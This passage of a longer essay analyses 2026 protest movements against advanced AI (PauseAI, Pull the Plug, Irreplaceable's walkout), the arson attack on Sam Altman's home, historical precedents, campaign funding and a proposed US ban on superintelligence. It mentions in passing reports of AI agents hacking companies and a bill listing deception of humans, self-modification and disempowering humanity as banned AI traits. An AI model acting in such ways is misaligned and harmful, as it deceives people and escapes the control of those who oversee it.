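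Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Many others talked about data centres and their water use. A graduate in computational intelligence said his main worry was human extinction, though he doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic. The people the reporter asked about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had not followed it, though the reporter had expected everyone to be discussing it. The organisers had evidently reached people who do not read about AI policy.

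San Francisco had its own protest in March, called Stop the AI Race. It was probably the march against Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) announced for 21 March. Goldman reports that members of Stop AI, a more confrontational group that split from PauseAI, took part.

IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and campaigners took the figure to Downing Street. At about the same time, news appeared that AI agents had hacked into companies. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. PauseAI also demonstrated in Berlin, after the heads of large AI companies warned about superintelligence. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) called it one of the first such rallies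 in Germany and asked why so few people who worry about AI protest.

On 21 November, PauseAI held what it described as its largest rally to date. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000 but does not say where the rally took place or how the crowd was counted. The figure is less reliable than February's because the report appeared on a small news site and seems to rely on PauseAI's own description. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street.

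| Date | Organisers | Main demand | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | PauseAI | A temporary stop to developing advanced AI | About 20 |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Company heads' support for a conditional pause | About 300 at the peak |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI | A moratorium until safety protocols are verifiable and democratic controls exist | About 1,000 |
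| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | State controls on AI and on the growth of data centres | Hundreds |

The organisation behind these protests is small. PauseAI says that it is active in more than 14 countries, that its national chapters are becoming separate legal bodies, and that PauseAI US is fully independent. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) puts the British chapter's costs at about £100,000 a year. The international organisation had paid all of this so far, but could guarantee funding only until the end of June. About 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would reliably turn up when asked. These figures predate the September surge.

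### The case against a movement

Many people in AI safety thought even this was too much. Until about 2023, most of them had tried to influence AI from inside companies, ministries and think tanks. In September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht advised funders and research organisations in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* to keep well away from attempts to build a popular movement. He argues that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge its success by whether it wins that demand. If the leaders change the demand, the members feel betrayed and the movement splits.

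Leicht thinks AI safety advocates need to change their demands often, because specialists keep learning which rules would help. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would now be campaigning for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so once seat belts have prevented as many as they can, everybody sees why the next campaign is about speed limits. Nobody can observe the probability of extinction in the same way, so he expects a safety movement either to cling to an outdated demand or to drift towards causes its members find more tangible, such as the environment or dislike of technology companies.

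PauseAI's demand changed little in 2026. In September, Miller summed it up as "not to develop the next generation of AI". Unlike a number, that wording does not go out of date, but a legislator would still have to define the next generation, which brings back Leicht's difficulty. The wider coalition supports his argument better. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited people to the December march with complaints about misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, data centres, and harm to women, racialised people and trans people, but did not mention fears of extinction.

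Leicht calls this capture. But extinction was never Pull the Plug's main concern, so the group did not drift away from it, and critics of AI safety would see the same development as an improvement. If newcomers bring their own grievances and the campaign comes to focus on those, the public has redefined the problem. An advocate cannot easily want both a mass movement and a guarantee that it will keep the advocate's priorities.

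He also worries that a movement would bring a chaotic force into AI policy, and some activists have a similar worry. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US said that American climate policy had become a partisan issue and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". They seem to have avoided it so far, since majorities in both parties said in the AP-NORC survey that AI was moving too fast. The protests probably had little to do with this, because a few hundred people in London are unlikely to affect how Republicans and Democrats view AI.

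Leicht's argument about authenticity applies more directly to the United States, where 99 senators voted in 2025 to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He believes they did so because opposition to it looked like a genuine popular mood, voiced by the populist right and not organised by AI safety groups. If a foundation had paid to build that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf (a fake grassroots campaign) and might have dismissed sincere voters along with it. PauseAI is open to this attack because of its largest funder. A grant does not make the two people outside Google DeepMind insincere, but legislators use protests to gauge public opinion, and they will discount a crowd that somebody paid to assemble.

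Leicht would prefer narrow organisations that speak for a particular group on a particular issue. His example is Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047 and has also campaigned for laws against sexual images of children. This model limits the damage if one campaign goes wrong. It also means giving up hope of a constituency large enough to win a pause, which he does not regard as a loss.

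### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The remaining objection is that the protesters' worst behavior will discredit the experts. Research on other movements suggests that a radical wing can help moderates by making them look reasonable, but only if the public can tell the two apart. Leicht thought that few people know enough about AI safety to do so, and events in April 2026 severely tested his prediction.

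On 10 April, somebody attacked Altman's house in San Francisco with an incendiary weapon. According to Goldman, the suspect, a 20-year-old man, also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that he was charged with attempted murder. Reporters soon found that he had posted on PauseAI's Discord server. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

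PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and described the man's connection to the group. He had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role, attended no events and taken part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also disclosed that a moderator had started deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

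The attack came five months after OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place because of an alleged threat by a co-founder of Stop AI. Stop AI's two founders had belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, expelled them for wanting to engage in illegal civil disobedience. Habermas quarrelled with Rudi Dutschke over direct action in 1967 for a similar reason, though PauseAI's rule is stricter because it also forbids peaceful law-breaking. Stop AI said that it had since removed both founders. It also said that the suspect in the April attack had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told it would.

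Commentators disagreed about how much responsibility the groups bear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised them, told Goldman that young, anxious followers can be "radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric" even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguished between groups that want to destroy technology and those that want to regulate it. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody had listened to their complaints. Weiss-Blatt does not resolve the difficulty that people have to be able to describe a real danger, and that a true warning of mass death will frighten some of those who hear it. Campaigners can still choose whether to tell a frightened audience that time has almost run out.

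PauseAI answered that without organised, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, but the case gives it little support, because the man spent two years on the group's server and the group did not draw him into any of its peaceful activities. But nobody can count the people who would have done something similar if they had not gone to a protest instead.

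Events partly supported Leicht's predictions about credibility. Journalists linked the whole movement to the attack on the basis of 34 messages in a public chat, as he had said they would. But the lasting harm he predicted to experts' credibility is hard to find, and the movement grew because of those experts. Five months later, newspapers were prominently reporting researchers' estimates of extinction risk, and Louise Haigh, Britain's first secretary of state, told the Trades Union Congress that the government needed to heed the warnings of those developing the technology.

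### Does regulation need an organised constituency?

PauseAI argues that expert agreement and public concern do not become law by themselves. Few people will vote on the issue, and the companies lobby every day. According to Miller, the group's task is to turn "loose public concern" into political pressure and keep it up for long enough.

He describes two ways this might work. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers act as a special interest group. Whenever a member of parliament deals with AI, 20 constituents ask for a meeting, as American sugar producers have done to protect their industry. In the other, a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens the country, PauseAI brings a million people to Westminster, and the prime minister opens negotiations for a global pause.

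A commenter on Miller's post put rough numbers on the second scenario, giving a 0.5 chance that protests would keep doubling in size every seven months, a 0.1 chance of a sufficiently shocking disaster, and a 0.1 chance that the government would act. The product is 0.5 per cent. Miller replied that the last two are not independent, because a government is far more likely to act after a disaster than in general, and that he would put the chance of a disaster at 0.3. The result then depends almost entirely on the chance that the government would act after a disaster, for which nobody has any data. If that chance were, say, even, the product would be 7.5 per cent.

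The commenter also disputed the doubling itself. Counting only marchers who wanted a pause, he or she got roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which is not clearly exponential. Miller accepted most of this and said that he had not meant seven months as an exact figure. If the November figure is right, growth has since been faster than he claimed, because at his rate 300 people in February would have become about 700 by then. Even so, tens of thousands had signed up in a week of alarming headlines, which is much easier than giving up a Saturday, and only about a thousand came.

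PauseAI UK has had some results in Parliament, mostly through small-scale lobbying. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but it gave the institute access to its next major model a couple of months after the letter. Miller mentions this sequence but does not prove that the letter caused the change. PauseAI also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, and he believes that three members used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled the group's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. Two members of the Commons, one member of the Lords and a few staff attended a screening in Parliament of a documentary about SB 1047.

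Twenty volunteers could do all this without a mass movement, and the September surge owed little to organising. Miller himself expects PauseAI to grow mainly because of AI progress, with the group there to receive people when they become worried. He could well be right that regulation needs an organised public, but events have not tested this, because in 2026 the public was not organised on anything like the scale he has in mind.

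### The precedent of genetically modified crops

In one well-documented case, protesters stopped a profitable new technology. Europeans paid little attention to genetically modified crops until 1996, but by 1999 the European Union had in effect stopped approving them. In 2023 a researcher on a summer programme about existential risk asked whether AI protesters could achieve something comparable by getting the United States to impose a temporary, unilateral pause within about five years. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of the crops and surveyed six historians, then spent about ten more hours on research into social movements.

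The change in Europe began with public opinion. Opposition to the crops rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain between 1996 and 1999, and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Newspapers had become much more hostile after the mad cow disease crisis, the first shipments of the crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Mad cow disease and Dolly had no logical connection with the safety of modified maize, but they made people more suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing to nature. National governments, some of which included Green parties, then imposed their own bans, and campaigners persuaded supermarkets to clear their shelves. The protests that attracted attention were often tiny. In one, activists dressed as superheroes occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, a leading seed company. The researcher found no demonstrations in the tens of thousands.

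AI protesters in 2023 had some of the same advantages. The public was worried, and the press covered small protests generously. But they had no allies in power who supported a pause, and the researcher thought this outweighed their advantages. Putting pressure on companies also looked less promising than it had with supermarkets. A shop will drop an ingredient that drives customers away, whereas AI developers were already losing money and counting on profits much later. The researcher advised protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, to name the companies responsible, and to ally themselves with artists.

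Some of this changed in 2026. Artists marched in February, and September's hacking incidents and warnings came closer to a triggering event than anything before them. The movement also has more political allies. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than 70 British parliamentarians had pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence. Such safeguards fall short of a pause, though, and Britain does not control the most important AI companies.

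The researcher had taken part in several AI protests and was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history. Genetically modified crops had little military or geopolitical importance, and each European government could restrict them without a treaty, but a lasting pause in AI would probably require rival powers to agree. The researcher also did not address whether a pause is desirable. A reader objected that specialists overwhelmingly consider the crops safe, and the researcher agreed that Europe had regulated them too strictly.

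The objection shows that the two movements rely on specialists differently. Opponents of modified crops mostly argued that the technology was morally unacceptable, and they kept arguing this when specialists said it was safe. A crop protester who lost the scientific argument could still object to large companies owning the seed supply. AI protesters usually carry the specialists' estimates on their placards. If researchers lowered their estimate of extinction from 10 per cent to one in a million, a marcher who had come because of the number would have little reason to return, though the illustrator with the flag would still have the same reason to protest.

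### Joining a demand or changing it

The protests reopen the question of whether to build the next generation of AI at all, which companies had settled among themselves. How much control citizens would gain over it depends on what policy follows. PauseAI wants a treaty under which an international AI Safety Agency would determine when developers can safely build more powerful systems, a largely technical decision. Any sufficiently large group of countries could also veto the release of a superhuman system, for instance because they expected no share of its benefits. This would allow governments to refuse a system that works exactly as intended, on grounds of fairness or freedom, and such a refusal is political in Habermas's sense.

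Marchers have little chance to alter PauseAI's demand. De Simone told Transformer that PauseAI US welcomes people with all kinds of worries, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Elmore tightly controls the group's message. Miller says the PauseAI name protects the main demand from distortion. Worries about jobs or autonomous weapons matter in themselves, Miller says, but are also "a good stepping stone" towards worrying about extinction. PauseAI UK generally defers to organisations such as MIRI on the text of a treaty. Volunteers may start projects and found local groups. The core activities of these groups are giving a standard talk, lobbying politicians for PauseAI's campaigns and bringing people to protests.

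One marcher in February, a musician called Andy, suggested a licensing scheme that would permit AI only for legitimate uses. This is a serious proposal that would regulate much that a pause on frontier models would leave alone. But he could not have put it to a vote in PauseAI, so he could either join the march anyway or leave and start another group.

Any campaign with a single aim works somewhat like this, and it is reasonable for PauseAI to insist on a pause. The April attack also gave organisers a good reason to be strict, since newspapers may report any stranger's message as the movement's opinion. The drawback is that people who march with PauseAI strengthen a demand that others wrote, whatever their reasons for coming.

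Pull the Plug goes further towards letting people define the problem, because a binding citizens' assembly could reach conclusions that the group's founders dislike. At the end of the February march, participants discussed their fears about AI in small groups, and the organisers welcomed disagreement. After the December march, Pull the Plug planned another gathering to discuss the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. These meetings come much closer to an exchange of reasons than the march itself, where a host asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies with its jobs, data and children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. But most of the people who came to talk had just marched together, so they were unlikely to meet anyone who wanted AI development to speed up.

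The protests had produced no binding decision by early December 2026. An amendment, a debate and a minister's speech count as influence in Habermas's terms, which is most of what he expects of protesters in his later standard. If governments agreed to a pause, its supporters could fairly argue that it would keep the question open because a pause, unlike extinction, can be reversed. British voters could end a national pause at the next election, but a global pause would last until the agency judged that the danger had passed, and no electorate could dismiss the agency.

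## The October 2026 walkout and who pays for the campaigns

PauseAI began with people who feared extinction and later drew in people with other complaints about AI. Irreplaceable, an organisation in the United States, started with those other complaints. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to win federal legislation. Within about two months they called a national walkout for Tuesday 20 October, under the slogan "Freeze AI Now".

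### What happened on 20 October

Six days before the walkout, Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partner organisations, including Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch, and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Two days later it listed 22. Few of the partners were known for work on AI. One exception was Stop the AI Race, which had lent its name to San Francisco's protest in March.

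Sources described the walkout's demand differently. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described a call for a national freeze and greater public participation in decisions about the technology. KQED reported a demand for a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. A sign-up form for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), gave the most precise version, a pause "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits".

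The condition about shared benefits goes well beyond SB 1047. It would keep even a perfectly safe system frozen if its owners meant to keep all the profit. Whether owners should keep all the profit is a practical question in Habermas's sense. But none of these versions specified who would write the plan, who would judge whether it was good enough, or what counts as AI development, which could mean training a new frontier model or a hospital adapting an old one.

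KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, including Los Angeles, New York and Florida. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (News 12, 2026) reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City, and a walkout at Fordham University. In Boston, organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard and five other universities outside the State House. Professors planned to walk out too, according to *‘It’s a black box’* (Adame, 2026).

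The figure of 50 is plausible, although on 16 October Irreplaceable listed only 22 sites, all marked "details coming soon". The list omitted San Francisco, SUNY Purchase and Fordham, where people did protest. If each of 50 places had drawn 30 people, the total would have been 1,500, more than PauseAI reported for its November rally, but a crowd of 30 on a campus could easily go unnoticed.

### Grievances from life and grievances from experts

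The campaign's page began with the claim that the people should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs". The organisers put seven quotations below the list of partners, under the heading "In their own words…". Five came from current or former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, including both companies' chief executives, and two from US senators. None came from a nurse, a student or anyone living beside a data centre. By 16 October the organisers had moved the list of sites above the quotations but kept all seven.

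In the first quotation, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI "might kill everyone". The other quotations were less direct. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress, but not for a freeze. Sam Altman warned of two ways in which things could go very badly, but the organisers quoted only the first, losing control of the future to AI.

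A campaign against company rule can consistently quote company staff. People reasonably give weight to an admission that could embarrass the speaker's employer, and they can accept a toxicologist's measurements without letting the toxicologist's firm write the law. Habermas's pragmatist model requires this separation between knowing about a danger and having the right to decide about it.

The organisers did stretch the evidence, though. On its home page, Irreplaceable claims that tech executives "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine" and do not care as long as the money keeps coming. Nothing in the quotations shows that they do not care. Altman called the loss of control something "we must avoid". He may have been insincere, but in that case his words are weak evidence of an admission.

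Further down the page came the everyday grievances. The organisers refused to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", and accused AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and surveilling communities. Protesters and the group's other material added water, electricity bills, children and schoolwork. People come to know about these things in quite different ways:

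| Grievance | Who raised it | How people can know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Irreplaceable; a final-year student at SUNY Purchase | From looking for work, and from forecasts |
| Weaker reading and writing | Another student there | From watching classmates |
| Water used by data centres | A sign in San Francisco | Directly, for some neighbours; otherwise from the press |
| Dearer electricity | Irreplaceable | The bill shows the rise, but blaming AI for it takes an analyst |
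| Surveillance | Irreplaceable | Mostly from journalists and researchers |
| Damage to the climate | Irreplaceable | From climate and energy researchers |
| Human extinction | AI company staff whom Irreplaceable quoted | From AI specialists |

Only some of the everyday grievances came from participants' own lives. Ryan Dolinsky, the final-year student in the first row, studies mathematics, computer science and social sciences and fears that AI will replace coding and other entry-level jobs. A graduate can soon find out whether that fear was justified. By contrast, people rely on specialists to understand climate damage almost as much as they do to understand the risk of extinction. The climate activists among Irreplaceable's founders came from a movement that had spent decades turning scientists' warnings into a popular cause, so it probably seemed natural to them to do the same with AI.

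Zoe Marks, the other student, told News 12 that people can no longer write basic essays without AI. She was exaggerating, but she was describing something she could see for herself. The ability to write was not among the four things that Irreplaceable refused to give up in its headline, so participants could raise problems that the campaign had not named there.

The students had less effect on the remedy. A freeze on development would leave every existing chatbot running, and those chatbots can already write essays. It would not close data centres or bring back jobs that companies had already automated. It would help Dolinsky only if current models cannot yet do the work that graduates hope to be paid for. A freeze is much better suited to the specialists' fear in the quotations, a future system that escapes control, than to the students' own reasons for supporting it.

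Irreplaceable might correct this later. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a timetable to 2030:

- In 2026, the group builds support among people already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to their children.
- In 2027, workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders join labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations to develop a shared federal agenda.
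- In 2028, candidates come under pressure to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown".
- In 2029, the movement pushes a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days.
- By 1 January 2030, binding rules are in force.

The second step is the most promising part of the plan by the test of definition, because nurses and parents could use it to ask for rules on hospitals and schools that a freeze would not provide. But the three demands for 2028 are already on the home page, where "a slowdown" means preventing AI that poses existential risks, so anyone who joins the discussion in 2027 will be adding detail to demands that have already been chosen.

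The timetable also follows the order that Trippenbach and colleagues recommended, from jobs and children to laws against catastrophe, though nothing indicates that Irreplaceable took the idea from them. Irreplaceable also differs by demanding an economic share for the public, whereas the laws they proposed did not address jobs. It is also open about its purpose, and readers who reach the bottom of its home page will learn that they would be joining a campaign against existential risk.

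People had some room to argue before the walkout. The MIT workshop on the evening of 13 October was to discuss AI's effects on labour, democracy and inequality, and its organisers asked people to "contribute your voice". They also invited participants to help organise the walkout, but others had already set its date and demand. A participant who came to think that a freeze was a mistake could have said so at the workshop, but could not have changed the demand.

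### The comparison with the nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable presents its walkout as the successor to the nuclear freeze campaign. According to its page, experts called a freeze naive, and then a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982 and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The photograph beside this account shows a march in 2022, not the 1982 rally.

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), an essay for *The Nation*, gives a fuller account of the nuclear freeze movement and urges campaigners to copy it. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. She thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved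 technical arguments and asked one side to act alone, whereas a full freeze by both sides would do neither.

The same year, peace activists in western Massachusetts put the proposal on the ballot in three state senate districts, and 59 per cent of voters approved it, in places that Ronald Reagan carried. About a third of the American electorate later voted on similar questions, which passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot. The coalition included retired admirals, labour unions and supporters of balanced budgets. Lovely cites the historian Henry Maar, who considers religious groups the movement's most significant backers and thinks the simple proposal democratised a debate that men with technical degrees had dominated.

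Forsberg, who wrote the freeze proposal, was an expert, so this history does not fit Irreplaceable's contrast between experts and the people. That makes it a better precedent than the organisers suggest for turning experts' warnings into democratic causes. Specialists had discussed the matter in terms of warhead numbers and accuracy, and Forsberg restated it as a question voters could answer yes or no. The voters did not write the text. But unlike a walkout or a petition, a referendum has a "no" campaign and counts the votes of people who reject the proposal.

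The claim about what the movement achieved is much weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn. In November 1983 the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks about them. The two governments were hardly easing their confrontation seventeen months after the rally. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986.

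The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles came in December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. The protests probably made arms control attractive to politicians who would otherwise have ignored it, and probably helped soften Reagan's language from 1984. That is considerable influence in Habermas's sense. But the movement did not get the nuclear freeze it demanded, so it can't be cited as a precedent for winning a freeze on AI.

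Forsberg's freeze would have bound both superpowers, while the Boston organisers called for a national one. Opponents can therefore object that China would continue, which is the kind of objection Forsberg designed her proposal to avoid. In 1982 the governments owned the weapons and could have stopped making them, whereas Congress would have to stop private companies. People also knew from Hiroshima that a nuclear war would be terrible, though they needed specialists to tell them how likely one was.

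Irreplaceable is smaller than the freeze campaign was, but the difference matters less than it seems. Its organisers had been at work for two months, while the freeze campaign took about two years to grow from three districts to its Central Park rally. The narrowness of the coalition is a bigger problem. None of the 22 partners listed in October was a church or a veterans' organisation, and several, such as Women's March and Sunrise Movement, are plainly on the left. Most Republicans in the AP-NORC survey also thought AI was developing too fast, but few of them would join a campaign through those groups.

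### The charge that the protest is manufactured

Some conservative writers doubt that such protests express public feeling. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026) relays a post by Leslie Eastman about a September march in San Francisco, a month before the walkout. A few dozen people walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall, where they wanted officials to declare an emergency. Eastman thought their "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" suggested that this was not a grassroots movement.

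Custom T-shirts are poor evidence that someone paid for the protest, since even five-a-side football teams have them. Eastman also stressed how small the crowd was, but anyone paying for a popular uprising would want more than a few dozen people.

In July, before Irreplaceable existed, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) made a different accusation, that the left was secretly behind opposition that looked conservative. Whether or not this is true of those groups, it does not fit the walkout, whose organisers named their left-wing partners at the top of the page. The organisers can fairly be criticised, though, for calling a coalition of established campaign groups "everyday Americans".

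A better example for the sceptics is a petition by the campaigning organisation Ekō, which was not part of the walkout. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* explains that a group of AI experts, artists, parents, workers, faith leaders and others put together a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published in January 2026. The group then asked Ekō to help turn it into the largest public campaign on AI in history, to give lawmakers "a political mandate". People who sign may sincerely agree with every word, but they are supplying acclamation for a finished document, and the organisers had decided what the signatures would prove before collecting any.

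Surveys by pollsters with no stake in the matter found majorities worried about the pace of AI before Irreplaceable launched, so "manufactured" is still the wrong word for that opinion. Organisers do decide which worries get a slogan and a date, which gives them considerable power over what legislators think the public wants.

### Money on both sides

The largest sums committed to the 2026 elections backed the AI industry's side, although some industry money went to supporters of regulation. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not co-ordinate with candidates. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that technology workers and unions had formed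 a $5 million super PAC to counter the more than $100 million of Silicon Valley money behind pro-AI candidates. Anthropic had given $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation. All these figures date from well before polling day and show what donors had committed, not what the committees had spent by November.

Some of the advocates are well funded too. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, received cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety funded research rather than protests. PauseAI UK, by contrast, runs on about £100,000 a year. Irreplaceable calls itself "people-powered" and asks visitors to donate, but its home page does not name its funders.

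Habermas's theory treats none of this as disqualifying in itself. His 2006 lecture holds that even strategic campaigns by powerful players can add facts and arguments to a debate, provided that the media are independent and citizens can answer back. *Between Facts and Norms* offers a test that suits this case. Opinions that become visible only because of undeclared money or organisational power lose their credibility as soon as people learn where the support came from, so he thought public opinion could be manipulated but not openly bought.

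Dolinsky's worry about finding a job would be just as credible if a billionaire had paid for Irreplaceable's website, because Dolinsky would have it anyway. Irreplaceable's claim to speak for everyday Americans depends more on who funds it. If most of its money turned out to come from one foundation concerned with extinction, readers would question why a campaign about jobs and electricity bills had put Hubinger's estimate first. The group could address that doubt by publishing a list of its large donors, which American law does not generally require nonprofits to do.

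Leading the Future discloses more, since super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Opponents have used what is publicly known. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) reported in October that Greg Casar, who leads the Progressive Caucus in the House of Representatives, wanted all Democrats to refuse AI billionaires' money. He said an effort to make a leading AI super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group, was having an impact. If he was right, publicity worked as Habermas expected, and money lost some of its power to persuade once people knew its source.

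But a super PAC can spend millions attacking a candidate over crime or taxes without giving voters any argument about AI to answer. Other legislators will still notice which candidate was attacked and what that candidate had said about AI companies. Disclosure does little against this, because the threat works better when everybody knows who is paying. Irreplaceable also threatens members of Congress who side with the companies, promising "hundreds of angry people at every town hall", but those people would have to come in person and ask about AI, and the member could reply.

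## The 2026 bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September, nearly seven weeks before the October walkout, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would go further than a freeze by permanently outlawing superintelligence and sending people who built it to prison. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before. Sanders and Casar wanted Congress to decide whether anyone should build the most powerful kind of AI at all, while the dispute over SB 1047 was about how carefully companies should build powerful AI.

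### What the bill would ban

The sponsors announced the bill before publishing it. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, dates its introduction to 3 September, but that day's press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming". The full text appeared on 23 September, without a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders has since introduced it as S. 5493; Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) links to the official Senate print with that number. The bill had not come to a vote by early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

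The bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and the sponsors changed it within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, covered any system that has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It also covered any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the published text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The second part now includes the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

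Dropping the word "match" narrowed the ban considerably, because the first version would also have covered artificial general intelligence, which only equals humans. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. It is still unclear from reports of the new wording which humans a system has to outperform. A model could outperform the average adult at most tasks and still lose to a specialist at every one of them, so the ban might apply much earlier if the standard is the average adult than if it is a specialist.

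The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason and Roll Call, these include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. In September the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already run.

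That reading is hard to fault, and it would also mean that a university with a copy of a sufficiently capable downloadable model possesses a banned system. A prosecutor would start from the bill's text, though the sponsors may have intended something milder. Under their summary, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign.

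The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047, and a year earlier Leicht had cited 10<sup>25</sup> as a limit that progress had already made unworkable. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then have to get a charter from the department, submit plans before developing a system, and get approval before releasing it.

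The pause has no end date, so its length would depend on the president, who appoints the department's leaders, and on Congress, which funds the department. A president who disliked regulation could fill the posts with like-minded people, issue weak rules and end the pause within months, while one who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the posts vacant.

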